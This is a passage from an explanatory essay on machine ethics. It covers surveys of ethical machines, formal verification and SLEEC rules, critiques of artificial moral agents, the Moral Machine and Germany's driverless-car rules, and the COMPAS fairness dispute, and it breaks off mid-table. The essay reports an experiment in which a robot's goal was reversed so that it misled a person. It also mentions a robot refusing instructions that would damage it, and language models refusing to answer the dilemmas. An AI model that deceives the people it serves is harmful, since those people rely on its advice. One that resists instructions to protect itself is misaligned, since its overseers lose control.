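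In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots or similar systems. Three were GenEth, Winfield's own robots and the robot that sat with patients. In the fourth, by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, a robot guarded a prisoner of war and had to decide whether to hit back when attacked. In the fifth, by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, a robot refused instructions that would have damaged it. All five systems had very limited ethics and were far from practical use.

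### What a survey of 48 machines found

Tolmeijer and colleagues assembled a larger sample, which also included software and detailed designs. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" combined with several names for the field, and got just over 700 results. They kept papers that focused on a machine's ethical behaviour and gave enough detail to build the machine. After following up related work, they had 49 papers describing 48 machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory behind each machine, and two computer scientists classified the technology.

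Most of the machines were top-down, and slightly under a quarter were hybrids that combined written rules with learning. In MedEthEx, one of the hybrids, people chose the duties and the machine learned how to balance them. Only about a tenth of the papers described machines that relied purely on learning. Duties and consequences were the most common ethical foundations. No machine used virtue ethics alone, perhaps because a rule is much easier to program than a character trait. It is also hard to tell from a few actions whether a machine has a virtue, since that depends on its reasons too.

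Nearly three in four machines were not designed for a specific domain, such as medicine or driving. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, usually a few example scenarios. About half of the remaining papers used tests, and the others used formal proofs. The field had no shared benchmarks, few data sets and no agreement on what counted as a correct output.

Such classifications involve some judgement. Tolmeijer and colleagues sent theirs to 45 of the original researchers. Eighteen replied, and twelve suggested changes, most minor. Even the basic labels can cause confusion. Winfield and colleagues use "top-down" for training a machine and "bottom-up" for constraining it with rules, the reverse of the usual meanings.

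The survey suggests some reasons why the approach stayed small. About three in four machines needed a person to prepare the input by hand, as MedEthEx needed someone to judge the patient's autonomy. This makes a machine hard to use on a ward, though it may be acceptable in a demonstration. Researchers seldom published their code, so others could not easily build on it. Without a shared test, no team could show that its machine was better than the previous one. Tolmeijer and colleagues also found separate groups of researchers who seemed to communicate little.

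These findings don't prove that the weaknesses kept the field small. A field with few researchers and little money would probably have the same weaknesses, and the survey did not compare machine ethics with a field that grew. The findings also don't show that written rules work worse than learning, because few teams tested either properly. The small share of learning systems is partly a result of how the survey chose its papers. It concentrated on machines with an ethical theory programmed into them, and its authors acknowledge that this left out some work that derives ethics from data about people.

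About two-fifths of the machines were described in papers from 2016 to 2018, when, according to the three-stage account, attention had moved to problems such as bias. The survey kept only the most comprehensive paper when an author had described similar systems several times, which may favour recent work. Still, the dates give no sign that researchers stopped building explicit ethical agents after 2016.

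The lack of a benchmark is avoidable. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that experts and the public largely agree on how to behave in most working situations, which don't involve dilemmas that divide people, such as abortion or runaway trolleys. They recommend collecting typical cases from one domain at a time, with answers that experts in that domain accept.

### Proving that a machine follows its rules

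Some researchers preferred formal verification to testing. A test covers only the situations that somebody tries, and a machine may fail in others. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a certain property in every situation that a model allows.

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist now at the University of Manchester, and colleagues used a method called model checking. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings as a set of possible states and the events that lead from one to another. They write the property they want as a formal statement. A program then explores every state that can arise and either confirms that the property holds or finds a sequence of events that violates it.

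According to Nallur, Dennis and colleagues verified in 2016 how an autonomous aircraft chose between plans. The chosen plan should raise no ethical concerns or, if every plan raised some, as few as possible. Verification gives a stronger guarantee than a few example scenarios can. If the aircraft later behaves differently from the verified model, engineers know there is a mistake to find and correct.

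The proof shows that the machine conforms to its specification, but it cannot show that the specification is right. Suppose a careless designer programmed an aircraft to minimise the number of ethical concerns without ranking them by seriousness. It might then accept one death to avoid two minor breaches of the rules of the air, and a model checker would correctly confirm that it had followed its instructions. Tolmeijer and colleagues note more generally that this kind of evaluation assumes a correct and widely accepted specification.

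The model can also be wrong about the world. Nallur objects that the aircraft's designers had to assume a single context they had foreseen.

### SLEEC rules

A proof is only as good as its specification, so it matters who writes the specification and whether they can understand it. A group centred on the University of York has developed a method for this called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set out a language for turning these kinds of norms into rules a computer can check. They designed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who found it easier to read than ordinary programming constructions when a rule had several exceptions.

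One of their examples is a firefighting drone that looks for fires with a camera and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. Filming bystanders raises a privacy problem, so the drone should warn them, but a loud alarm close to a person is unpleasant. One sample rule deals with both concerns:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

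The first line makes the drone sound its alarm when the camera starts. The second makes it return to base instead if somebody is nearby. The third cancels both requirements if the air is hotter than 35 °C, on the grounds that there is probably a fire and that fighting it matters more than a bystander's privacy. Rules can also have deadlines. Another version requires the drone to sound the alarm within two seconds and sends it back to base if it cannot, for instance because the loudspeaker is broken.

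The method first uses software to translate the rules into a mathematical notation for processes that unfold over time. A model checker then looks for conflicting or redundant rules, and the experts revise the rules until none remain. Finally, the software checks whether a model of the machine, supplied by its developers, obeys the rules.

The second stage is valuable because rules that seem reasonable separately can conflict. In the same set of examples, one rule requires the alarm when the camera starts near a person, and another forbids the drone from going home for five minutes after an alarm. Together with the rule above, they could both require a drone to go home and forbid it from doing so.

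Like all verification, the third stage cannot detect a mistake in the rules it checks against. In a heatwave the air can reach 35 °C without any fire. A drone following the sample rule would then film bystanders without warning them, and the checker would find nothing wrong. The rule is only an illustration, but it shows how a factual mistake can look like a moral judgement once it is written into a specification as a number. A lawyer who reads the rule can at least spot the mistake.

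Other researchers have made the method easier to use. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool for writing and analysing these rules, intended for lawyers, ethicists and philosophers who may lack technical training. Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026), in *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, give a tutorial on the whole process, from collecting the norms to checking a design. Their example is a robot that helps people dress.

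SLEEC also differs from what the Andersons had in mind because a machine built this way only needs to be an implicit ethical agent. Its developers treat ethical norms as design requirements, alongside performance and reliability.

### The 2026 workshop in Manchester

This line of research now has a regular meeting, the International Workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR). The first took place in Manchester in November 2024, and Dennis recalls that only about five people attended. The third was held at the University of Manchester on 3 November 2026, with a tutorial the day before. Its organisers asked for papers on logics for ethics and on ways to specify and verify ethical behaviour (FEAR, 2026).

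Scallan (2026), in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*, reports on the tutorial, which drew economists, engineers, religious thinkers and policy experts. Dennis, who chaired the programme, described "a lively and enthusiastic community", though Scallan calls it a small group. Radu Calinescu of York presented SLEEC there and gave a keynote the next day.

Another speaker, the economist Marcus Pivato, discussed how to choose a moral theory when nobody knows which one is correct. One proposal is to treat the theories as voters. Each theory ranks the possible actions, an action earns more points the higher it is ranked, and the machine takes the action with the most points. Scallan found this more attractive than Pivato did. The designer would not have to commit to a single theory, but somebody would still have to decide which theories to include.

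Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues (2026) organised a workshop in Singapore in January 2026 for researchers who write rules and those who expect ethical behaviour to emerge without them. They believed it was the first international workshop to bring the two approaches together explicitly. Allen, Smit and Wallach had begun to argue for combining them more than twenty years earlier.

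## Should machines make moral decisions at all?

The people who built ethical machines mostly wanted to find out whether it was possible. Their critics doubt that anyone should use the results, and some think the aim itself is a mistake. One way to sort their objections is to ask whether each would still apply if the machine only gave advice and a person made every decision. Those that would still apply count against any moral reasoning in machines, while the rest count only against leaving the machine unsupervised, and an outside check might answer them.

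### Limited knowledge and computing power

Miles Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argued that a machine could behave badly even if philosophers agreed on a moral theory and programmers translated it without a mistake. His reasons were the nature of ethics, the limits of computers and the complexity of the world. Machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but it could not guarantee it.

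Computing limits matter even in simple work. If a care robot has three options at each step and compares whole plans by their consequences, ten steps allow 59,049 plans and twenty steps allow about 3.5 billion. The robot has to ignore most of them, possibly including the best one. The robot may also lack a crucial fact, such as a patient's allergy.

Passamonti (2024) makes the stronger claim that the "halting problem" prevents machines that learn their moral principles bottom-up from reproducing human moral reasoning or being moral agents. The problem is to work out whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever, and Turing proved that no single procedure can do this for every possible program. Passamonti seems to require too much of these machines. A robot doesn't need a method that settles every conceivable case, and its designer can make it stop after two seconds and call a nurse.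 There is also no good evidence that people have such a method.

People also act on partial knowledge after considering only a few options, so it matters whether a person or a machine would do better at a particular task. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2021) compare a human driver with a driverless car in a split-second emergency. The driver can only act on instinct, but the car may have time to take moral considerations into account. They are probably right about the time, but a car that only counted pedestrians would still be making a crude moral judgment.

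Brundage's objection still applies to a machine that only gives advice, though it is less serious there because a nurse who knows about the allergy can reject the advice. The objection is mainly a reason not to rely on a machine's moral reasoning alone.

### Is a safe machine enough?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argued that machine ethicists had given no good enough reason to build machines that make moral decisions. The ethicists had said that such machines were inevitable, would prevent harm and could handle situations too complex to foresee. They had also said that the machines would earn public trust, refuse immoral orders, reason better than people and teach people about morality.

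On harm, they replied that engineers already know how to make dangerous machines safe. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. In their view, engineers should treat robots the same way and call them safe rather than moral, because the word "moral" encourages users to believe that a robot cares about them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also denied that a machine needs moral reasoning just because lives depend on it. For example, the AI system Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's speech and breathing, but the operator still decides what to do.

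In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators replied to the reasons in turn but often disagreed with one another. Alan Winfield agreed with the critics about inevitability. Fabio Fossa objected that Corti is a poor test because it is not autonomous, whereas a fully automatic emergency service would have to take over the moral part of the operator's job. That is true, but people can still choose not to automate the service.

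Fossa's better example is a robot that feeds a very weak patient whose judgement is sound. The patient decides to stop eating and die, but the robot carries on feeding without causing any injury. It is safe, but it may be acting wrongly. Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

- The robot could prevent a harm that it did not cause, for example by rescuing someone from a river.
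- It must put one person's safety before another's, as a triage robot would if there were too little medicine.
- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment.

Somebody has to make a moral choice in these cases, but it need not be the machine. A hospital could decide in advance that when a competent patient refuses food, the robot must stop feeding them and call a doctor. Engineers could program this as an ordinary rule, which would make the robot an implicit ethical agent. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, thinks implicit agents are enough wherever a machine works in a limited domain. In his view, machines will need their own moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move around freely.

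Formosa and Ryan's position is closer to this view than it first appears. They want a machine to make its own moral judgements only in cases like these three, and only when leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much designers can foresee and how far they can restrict a machine's surroundings.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have more confidence in restricting what machines do and where they operate. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but this is harmless because it only plays the board game Go. Robbins later gave the example of a dishwasher, which cannot hit anyone because it works inside a box. Formosa and Ryan reply that an equivalent box for driverless cars would have to keep out pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Outside it, people would still depend on human drivers, who may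 be more dangerous than driverless cars.

Adam Poulsen's design for a wheelchair combines moral reasoning with a safety limit that always takes priority. Sensors stop the chair when something is close. Otherwise, the chair can let an impatient user steer, because that user values independence, but it takes back control before a collision. Poulsen would allow this kind of moral reasoning in care, where a robot has to adapt to each person, but probably not in a surgical robot.

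The argument about immoral orders has a similar answer. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman trying to escape a violent partner in a car that won't start because she has been drinking. They use the case to show how hard it is to program the right response. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car without moral reasoning does no better, since it cannot consider the danger to her at all. But an emergency override might solve the problem without moral reasoning.

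The claim that building these machines teaches people about morality is more convincing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that human moral judgement depends heavily on emotion and circumstances, which ethical theories leave out. But the Andersons' medical adviser produced a principle that the Andersons say nobody had stated explicitly before. This is a reason to do the research, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would allow it to continue. They wanted a moratorium only on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield called the moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially.

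### Whose values, and what happens to people's own?

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) considered the case for machine ethics as a whole. They thought it could improve the behaviour of both machines and people, but they identified four risks. Moral machines might fail, or someone might corrupt them. They might push aside other value systems. Researchers might create machines with moral claims of their own. And people who rely on moral machines might lose some of their capacity for moral agency.

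The risk to other values arises because people disagree about ethics. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that machine ethics is pointless without universal agreement on which theory to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that medicine and the laws of war have broadly accepted principles, and that people make moral decisions every day despite their disagreements. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can build such machines, but it doesn't remove the risk, because a manufacturer can put a mistaken view into a million machines and affect far more people than one doctor who holds the same view.

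Formal proof does not remove this problem. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a model of the consequence engine in Winfield's robot, but somebody else still had to choose the ethical priorities.

The risk to people's own moral capacity is often called moral deskilling. Aristotle thought that people learn to live well partly by practising moral judgement, so they might lose the skill if machines made the judgements for them. Formosa and Ryan accept that this could happen if moral machines became common. They reply that people would still exercise judgement in their relationships, elections, literature and even video games, though neither side offers measurements.

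The disagreement about values and the worry about deskilling both apply to machines that only give advice. A nurse who accepts the machine's recommendation every time is still officially in charge but gets little practice at deciding. The concern about machines having moral claims of their own, however, mostly depends on whether they are conscious. Formosa and Ryan compare such machines to children, whose ability to suffer is a reason to treat them well but not a reason to avoid having them.

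### How an ethical robot became a harmful one

The risk that somebody will corrupt an ethical machine is practical as well as theoretical. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested it with two 60 cm humanoid robots. One stood in for a person playing a game in which one of two buttons brought a reward and the other a penalty. The second robot was an assistant that had information about which button was right. Like Winfield's earlier robot, it simulated each action it could take and scored the results.

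At first the score depended only on how well the person did, so the assistant stepped in only to point out the right button when the person was going towards the wrong one.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that the score depended on the assistant's own reward. The assistant went straight to the right button and ignored the person. In a third version, they made the person's loss count as success, and the assistant pointed to the wrong button whenever the person was going towards the right one.

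The assistant had the same knowledge and made the same predictions in all three versions. To help people, a robot needs to know what they want and how they will react. Anyone who controls the robot can use that knowledge against them, so improving its understanding of people could also make it more harmful.

The experiment shows that an ethical layer doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since users cannot easily tell which version they have. It doesn't show that moral reasoning is especially dangerous. Reversing any robot's goal can be expected to reverse its behaviour, including that of a robot that predicts people's reactions in order to sell them things.

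The harmful assistant also did damage just by giving advice. The experimenters had programmed the robot playing the person to follow the assistant's suggestions, but real people may also follow a machine that is usually right. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore not enough if that person cannot independently check the advice.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shutting it down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, so they also called for laws and regulation. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue that designers, users and regulators all need a way to verify what a machine does, because its motivation comes from them, while people often have their own motives for behaving well.

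### Who answers for the machine's choice?

Suppose a care robot accepts a patient's refusal of medicine and the patient dies. A nurse who had made that choice could explain it and might lose their job if they had been careless. Punishing the robot makes little sense. Its programmers may say they could not have foreseen the case, and the hospital may say it relied on the manufacturer. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because nobody seems fully responsible for the death.

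Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, considers it immoral to use a weapon without a clear chain of accountability. There is also evidence that people treat robots as if they were responsible, which could let their developers avoid blame.

Susan and Michael Anderson want the blame to fall on the people who design and build the machine. They think it is an advantage that their machines lack the qualities that would make a machine morally responsible. Formosa and Ryan think the law can fill any remaining gap in responsibility. It could make the manufacturers or owners of driverless cars fully liable, or make every user pay for insurance. A dog's owner can already be liable for what the dog does without controlling its every movement.

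Insurance would compensate the victims, but it would not establish whether the robot's choice was right, and some people would still want an individual punished. Assigning liability in advance is still useful because a company that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to test its robots, record their decisions and limit what they can do.

Having the robot advise and a person decide answers the objection only if that person has enough time, information and authority to disagree. A nurse who has a few seconds and no explanation of the robot's advice may take the blame for a choice that was really the machine's.

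In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) rejects the usual terms of this debate, arguing that a truly autonomous machine is ethical by definition. For Hooker, behaviour counts as action only if coherent reasons can explain it, and a Kantian argument like the one about false promises is supposed to show that unethical reasons are incoherent. Hooker also thinks ethics would do better without the idea of responsibility.

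This theory is consistent but gives little practical protection. Hooker imagines a household robot that destroys the furniture whenever its owner is away. Under the theory, the robot is not exercising autonomy, so the owner may lock it in a closet. But the owner still needs to find out what the robot is doing, be able to stop it, and know who will pay for the furniture.

### Some domains but not others

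Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, accepts moral decisions by machines in some domains and opposes them in others. She restated this position in October in Perfil's interview *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026). Her general principle is that people should use machines only to strengthen human self-determination.

Misselhorn is cautious mainly because moral decisions depend on context and relationships. A person in an emergency may save their own child first. But if a programmer made this a general rule for cars, the rule would ignore the equal claims of everyone else's children. A human driver can also respond to the situation as it is, while an automated car follows a judgement that somebody made beforehand.

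If machines are to decide who lives and who dies, she thinks the state should choose their algorithms, because protecting citizens is the state's duty and not a private company's. But under that same duty, the state can't choose a rule that sacrifices innocent people to save a larger number. This rules out the simplest utilitarian rule, but doesn't settle what a car should do when every option will kill someone.

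A domain-by-domain approach fits the objections better than a single answer for all machines. Disagreement about values and the danger of deskilling count against moral reasoning even in a machine that only advises, but they seem to be reasons to limit and vary its use rather than ban it. The stronger objections, about missing knowledge, tampering and responsibility, are mainly reasons not to trust the machine's judgement on its own. Even supporters such as the Andersons want to keep people involved where the ethics is in dispute, and Formosa and Ryan, also supporters, think this may be right for weapons designed to kill.

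But a person supervising a machine may be too slow or stop paying attention. Other checks can work without constant attention, such as the hard stop in Poulsen's wheelchair or an inspection by someone who did not build the machine. Winfield would want public consultation before anyone used explicit ethical agents, followed by stricter testing and regulation than ordinary robots face.

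## How did driverless cars and risk scores make the problems specific?

From 2015, psychologists and computer scientists asked huge numbers of people what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone, in perhaps the largest public consultation on machine ethics. Around the same time, journalists and statisticians began arguing about a program that American courts already used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. Earlier writers had asked how a machine should behave in general, but these debates were about particular machines, and both sides could use numbers to support their arguments.

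### A car that might kill its passenger

The driverless-car dilemma is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In a typical case, the car's brakes fail as it approaches a group of pedestrians, and it can miss them only by swerving into a barrier and killing its passenger. Somebody has to program the car's response in advance, so the puzzle began to look like an engineering decision.

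*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016, described six online surveys of Americans. In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

People were much less keen to own such a car. In another survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. They still thought the car that would sacrifice its passengers was more moral.

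This is a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths but each buyer has a reason to choose a car that protects its own passengers. Governments often solve such problems with a law that binds everybody, but most participants disapproved of such a law for driverless cars. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

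Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented. As an invented example, suppose driverless cars would prevent 900 of a country's 1,000 road deaths each year, and the self-sacrifice law would prevent ten more. If the law put buyers off and delayed the cars by a year, 900 more people would die, and the law would take 90 years to save that many.

The surveys paid participants 25 cents each and asked about cars that nobody could yet buy, so they are weak evidence of what people would actually buy. The researchers accepted that attitudes might change. But the gap between what people praised and what they said they would buy appeared in several surveys with different questions, so the wording probably didn't cause it.

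### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team that turned the dilemma into an online game called the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. (The project's own page, Rahwan.me's *Moral Machine*, now gives a total of over 100 million.)

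Each session consisted of 13 accidents. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would spare one group of one to five characters and kill another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The accidents varied in nine ways:

- whether the characters were human or pets, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status
- how many there were in each group
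- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

Several of these features usually changed at once, so the researchers could not tell a visitor's reason from a single click. They mixed the features at random and used conjoint analysis, which isolates the effect of one feature by averaging over all the others. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. In a choice between a young group and an old one, the young group survived about three times in four.

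Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They also tended to favour women, fit people, people of high status and pedestrians who crossed legally. They had only a slight preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women.

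Some differences between countries were correlated with economic and legal conditions. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in more unequal countries were more inclined to save characters of high status. These patterns suggest that the answers reflect real differences between the countries. But the visitors chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of their countries.

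### What the clicks can and cannot justify

*The Immoral Machine* (2019) accused the team of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about cars, morality and the law. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin stated their objection in the title of their 2019 letter to Nature, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

One problem with the Moral Machine is that visitors could not say that age or sex should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar choices to about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. Other participants had a third option, to treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent took it. Bigman and Gray also imagined a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white characters. The choices might well reveal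 a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted cars to discriminate by race.

The Moral Machine team replied that the third option, treating people equally, was attractive partly because it left out the word "kill", and that it could just as well have said the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore sex.

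The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors, who used sliders to show how much each feature should count, with the midpoint meaning not at all. Most visitors still favoured the young, but the most common answer for social status was that it should not count. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier clicks, which may have biased the answers towards those clicks. The preference for the young may therefore be weaker than it looks, and there is little evidence that people want cars to favour those of high status.

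Even people's genuine preferences do not establish what the policy should be. In reply to this objection, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, agreed that experts should settle the rules rather than a referendum. They argued that officials still need to know what the public thinks, if only to explain why they are doing something else. This is reasonable, but it makes the experiment much less important to machine ethics, because the results can help officials predict a public reaction but not determine which rule is right.

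*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* summarises a 2018 argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that trolley cases present the design of cars as a purely moral problem and leave out the need for a political solution. People who disagree about ethics still have to share roads, so they need legal rules that most of them can accept.

The most common objection is that these crashes hardly ever happen. For one to occur, the car must approach a crossing too fast, its brakes must fail, it must have no other way to avoid a collision, and the pedestrians must stand still. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls arguments from such cases too contrived to be of practical use.

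A real car would also lack the information needed to choose between victims. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2015) pointed out that a car cannot easily determine how many people are in the next vehicle or how badly a collision would hurt them. It therefore considered general rules, such as slowing down and avoiding people, more practical than such choices. The Moral Machine's scenarios, by contrast, specified exactly who everyone was and who would die. Its designers admitted that this was unrealistic but said they needed it to keep the project manageable.

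They had a good answer to the charge of rarity, which is that cars distribute small risks all the time. When a car drives between a truck and a cyclist, moving away from one brings it closer to the other. The difference on any one journey is tiny, but over millions of miles it decides who dies. They gave an example with two possible programs:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
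| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs save 80 lives, so we cannot choose between them by counting deaths. This is a convincing reason to study how cars distribute risk, but a weaker reason to study it through crashes in which every outcome is certain. Awad and colleagues accept that their data do not solve the problem and treat the data as a starting point. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also defends trolley cases as a way to think about such choices.

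Later researchers have studied situations closer to ordinary driving. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* proposes testing whether cars have the common sense that people expect of a human driver. *Goodness behind a wheel* uses realistic traffic simulations to study moral judgement.

### Germany's rules

Germany had already issued official guidance before the Moral Machine's results appeared. Its transport minister set up a panel of 14 experts, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which published 20 rules in June 2017. Four of them deal most directly with crashes:

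- Rule 5 requires designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for example by making cars drive defensively.
- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 holds that a choice between one human life and another depends on the specific situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids weighing victims against one another, but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

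Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, says in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But they cannot avoid the matter entirely, because someone has to choose how the car behaves, and even a car that always brakes and stays in its lane will kill some people and spare others.

Rule 9 seems to contradict itself, because a program that reduces the number of victims appears to weigh them against one another. The commission answered that nobody knows before a journey who the victims will be, so a program that reduces everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including the people it later harms, much as vaccination is. This reasoning no longer applies once the victims are identifiable, and the commission refused to let a car kill one person to save several others. Its members could not agree on cases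 in which everyone involved was already in danger.

This reasoning favours Program A over Program B. Program A cuts deaths by 81 per cent among passengers and 75 per cent among cyclists, so both groups benefit to a similar degree. Program B cuts deaths by 99 per cent among passengers but 5 per cent among cyclists.

The commission was less clear about the original dilemma. It said that nobody has a duty to die for others just because they are using a car, which counts against a law requiring self-sacrifice. But it also said that those who create a risk on the roads must not sacrifice people who had no part in it, which seems to favour the pedestrians.

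The public agreed with the commission about animals but not about age. Awad and colleagues did not ask for the rule to change, but they warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. If Bigman and Gray are right, the backlash might be smaller than the online responses suggest. Rule 9 also has a practical advantage, because a car that cannot detect a person's age automatically complies with the part about age. Traffic Technology Today reports that the German cabinet adopted a plan to implement the commission's results.

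### Language models answer the same dilemmas

The Moral Machine has since become a test for language models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75 models or versions of models. Takemoto calculated the same nine effects for each as in the original experiment, then measured their overall distance from the human averages.

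Larger models were closer to the human averages. The distance D fell with the model's size S, measured by its number of adjustable weights, roughly as follows:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large was therefore about 21 per cent closer. The same formula implies that halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained about half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones.

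The test measures only how closely a model's choices match those of people who used a website, though Takemoto calls a closer match an improvement in moral judgement. A model that followed the German rules and ignored age would have an age effect of 0. The human effect is 0.49, so age alone would put the model at least 0.49 away from the human averages. A model that favoured the young as strongly as the website's visitors did would score better. Takemoto accepts that the human data come mostly from Western countries and do not represent a universal moral standard.

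Like the visitors, the models had to choose one of two outcomes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which used similar dilemmas, found that models often refused to answer at first. Refusing to rank people by age or status in a questionnaire may be reasonable, although a car can't refuse to respond to an emergency.

### A score for future crime

The car dilemmas were hypothetical, but risk scores already affected people's liberty. COMPAS, a widely used system from the company Northpointe, scored defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. The scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. ProPublica pointed out that defendants could not find out what had produced their scores, because Northpointe kept the exact calculations secret.

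In 2016, the American news organisation described its investigation in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained scores from Broward County in Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. They then checked whether police had arrested each person for a new offence within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The results for black and white defendants were:

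| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica focused on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to have a low score.

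Northpointe relied on the third row. It replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone, and a higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups. It attributed the unequal error rates to the groups' different rates of reoffending, 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown any racial bias.

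ProPublica did make at least one mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had applied a cut-off date only to people who did not reoffend, and so had included too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. But it hardly changed the error rates in the first two rows, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. It mainly affects the third row, which Northpointe relied on.

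### Why the two standards conflict

The two sides disagreed because they applied different standards of fairness to the same figures, not because either had made an arithmetical mistake. A small example shows that no score could have met both standards.

A hypothetical risk score is used on two groups of 100 people. In group 1, 50 people will reoffend, and in group 2, 30 will. The score flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. The score is fair by Northpointe's standard.

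| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 30 |
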